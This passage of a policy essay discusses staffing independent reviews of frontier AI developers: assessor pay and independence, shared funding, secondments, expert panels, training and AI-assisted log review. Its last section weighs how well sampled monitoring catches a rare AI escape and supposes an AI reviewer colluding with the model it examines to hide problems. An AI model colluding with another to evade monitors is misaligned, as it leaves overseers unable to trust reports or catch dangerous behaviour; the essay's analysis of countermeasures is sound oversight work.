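The hope of a future job at a developer may threaten an assessor's independence more than a past job there, and waiting periods for former employees don't address it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessor on £145,000 could earn £400,000 at the developer she is reviewing. Over three years, she would earn an extra £765,000. If a harsh report cut her chance of getting the job by 20 percentage points, her expected loss would be £153,000, more than a year's pay. If the verification body paid her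 £250,000, the expected loss would fall to £90,000. Higher pay would therefore protect her independence as well as help to recruit her.

### Paying for assessors

A common fund would address the shortage of money and make assessors less dependent on any one developer. It would cost about $56 million, or $9 million per developer, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the FRONTIER Act's $5 billion threshold. This estimate assumes that each of the 67 assessors in the middle estimate costs $400,000 a year with overheads, and that each of the 72 model tests (six developers, three models each, four risks) uses as much computing as METR's Hugging Face investigation.

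The British institute is the best evidence that steady public money can build a capable team, since it has hired more than 100 technical staff even though qualified people are widely said to be scarce. But whoever controls a common fund can also cut it, and CAISI's recent history shows that a government can quickly change its mind about who leads a testing body and what it may publish. A fund with several years of money committed by more than one source would be safer than an annual grant.

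A fund should stop verification bodies from depending on the developers they check, but contributions in kind from those developers bring the dependence back. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The lab will detect biological threats, so the credits are not an immediate problem. They could become one if the government asked the lab's scientists to judge those companies' biological safeguards.

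Governments can pay specialists more without raising every civil servant's salary, as the AI Security Institute does with its allowance. The institute has recruited people who could probably earn more elsewhere, so it may not need to match the companies' pay. Competitive pay would attract people from the companies, but it would also draw staff from nonprofits that have less money than governments. If CAISI hired ten people from METR, it would become a better regulator, but METR would be weaker as a verification body and the total number of assessors would stay the same.

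### Sharing the specialists

Kratsios suggested "tours of duty", in which skilled people work for the government for a limited time and could bring current knowledge that a permanent official might lack. The evidence is mostly that able people have accepted such moves, since nobody seems to have compared their work with that of permanent staff. Short tours also waste time. If each lasts two years and a newcomer needs six months for vetting and learning the job, the government loses a quarter of the time it pays for.

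A secondment, in which someone works elsewhere while keeping their job, is riskier when their employer is a frontier company. An OpenAI engineer on loan to a regulator might go easy on OpenAI because she would be going back. If the regulator sent her to review Anthropic instead, she would see a competitor's secrets. Secondments between governments, universities and verification bodies would avoid most of these risks, but they could only spread existing experience more evenly.

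Shared panels make better use of the scarcest specialists. The twelve-person firm in the Californian example hired two virologists for a total of 20 days a year. Five such firms would have 100 days between them, but if one firm got all the biology reviews in a year, the other firms' 80 days would go unused. A common panel could send the virologists wherever there was work. The FRONTIER Act would set up expert panels to advise on licences, so some specialists would evidently be expected to serve more than one body. But advising on licences is a different task from carrying out reviews, and there is little evidence yet on how panels would perform in reviews.

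Firms that share an expert could all make the same mistake. If five firms rely on the same virologist and she doesn't notice that a biology test comes from a textbook, a second review will miss it too. With a different virologist at each firm, one of them might notice. A panel should therefore have several experts in each field, and a regulator that orders a second review should ask for a different expert.

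### Training new people

Training is the only one of these remedies that increases the number of qualified people rather than moving existing ones around. It is slow, and the people best able to teach are already doing the reviews. If ten experienced evaluators each spent a fifth of their time teaching, the field would immediately lose the equivalent of two evaluators' work and gain nothing until the trainees became useful. The teaching would be worthwhile if each evaluator trained two people a year who stayed in the field, but a firm might reasonably fear that a frontier company would hire its trainees before the firm benefited from their work.

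Public money would reduce that problem, because a government benefits from a trained assessor wherever in the country she works. The UK Treasury has announced a centre in Manchester to train government cyber and AI experts, and further money for government purchases of new AI products, including assurance tools. Both may help indirectly. A steady supply of reviews would probably help more, because graduates of any course would need real work to become good assessors.

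Universities could supply virologists, statisticians and laboratories for supervised trials. Their students could do simpler jobs that require patience and consistency but no access to secrets, as 155 students did when they searched for New York employers' bias audits. Reviewing a frontier developer would require secure rooms and quick answers, and academics depend on publishing, which a developer's confidentiality rules may prevent. Departments that accept research money or free computing from developers would also have conflicts of interest.

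### Letting AI do more of the review

AI tools could reduce the number of people a review needs, and some already do. The British institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so that other testers don't have to build their own. The larger gains would come from AI agents that read records. If a developer has a million logs of its agents at work, and each takes ten minutes to read, one person would need about 167,000 hours, or about 95 years of work, to read them all.

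An AI reviewer might flag 2,000 of the logs as suspicious. Human assessors could read all of those and a random 1,000 of the rest in 500 hours, or about twelve weeks for one person. If they found nothing serious in the random sample, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the unflagged logs contained a serious problem, using the rule for failed attacks (3 divided by the number of trials). That could still leave almost 3,000 problem logs among the 998,000 unflagged ones. The sample is therefore reassuring about common misbehaviour, but not about an escape that would be a disaster even if it happened only once.

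The AI agents in METR's Hugging Face investigation had worse judgement than people, but such agents will improve, probably faster than any scheme can train assessors. However, a stronger AI reviewer from the company under review may share the blind spots of the model it is examining, or help that model hide something. Assessors could run two AI reviewers from different developers and read every log on which the reviewers disagree. They should also plant known faults in the logs, because the reviewers will not disagree about a fault they both miss.
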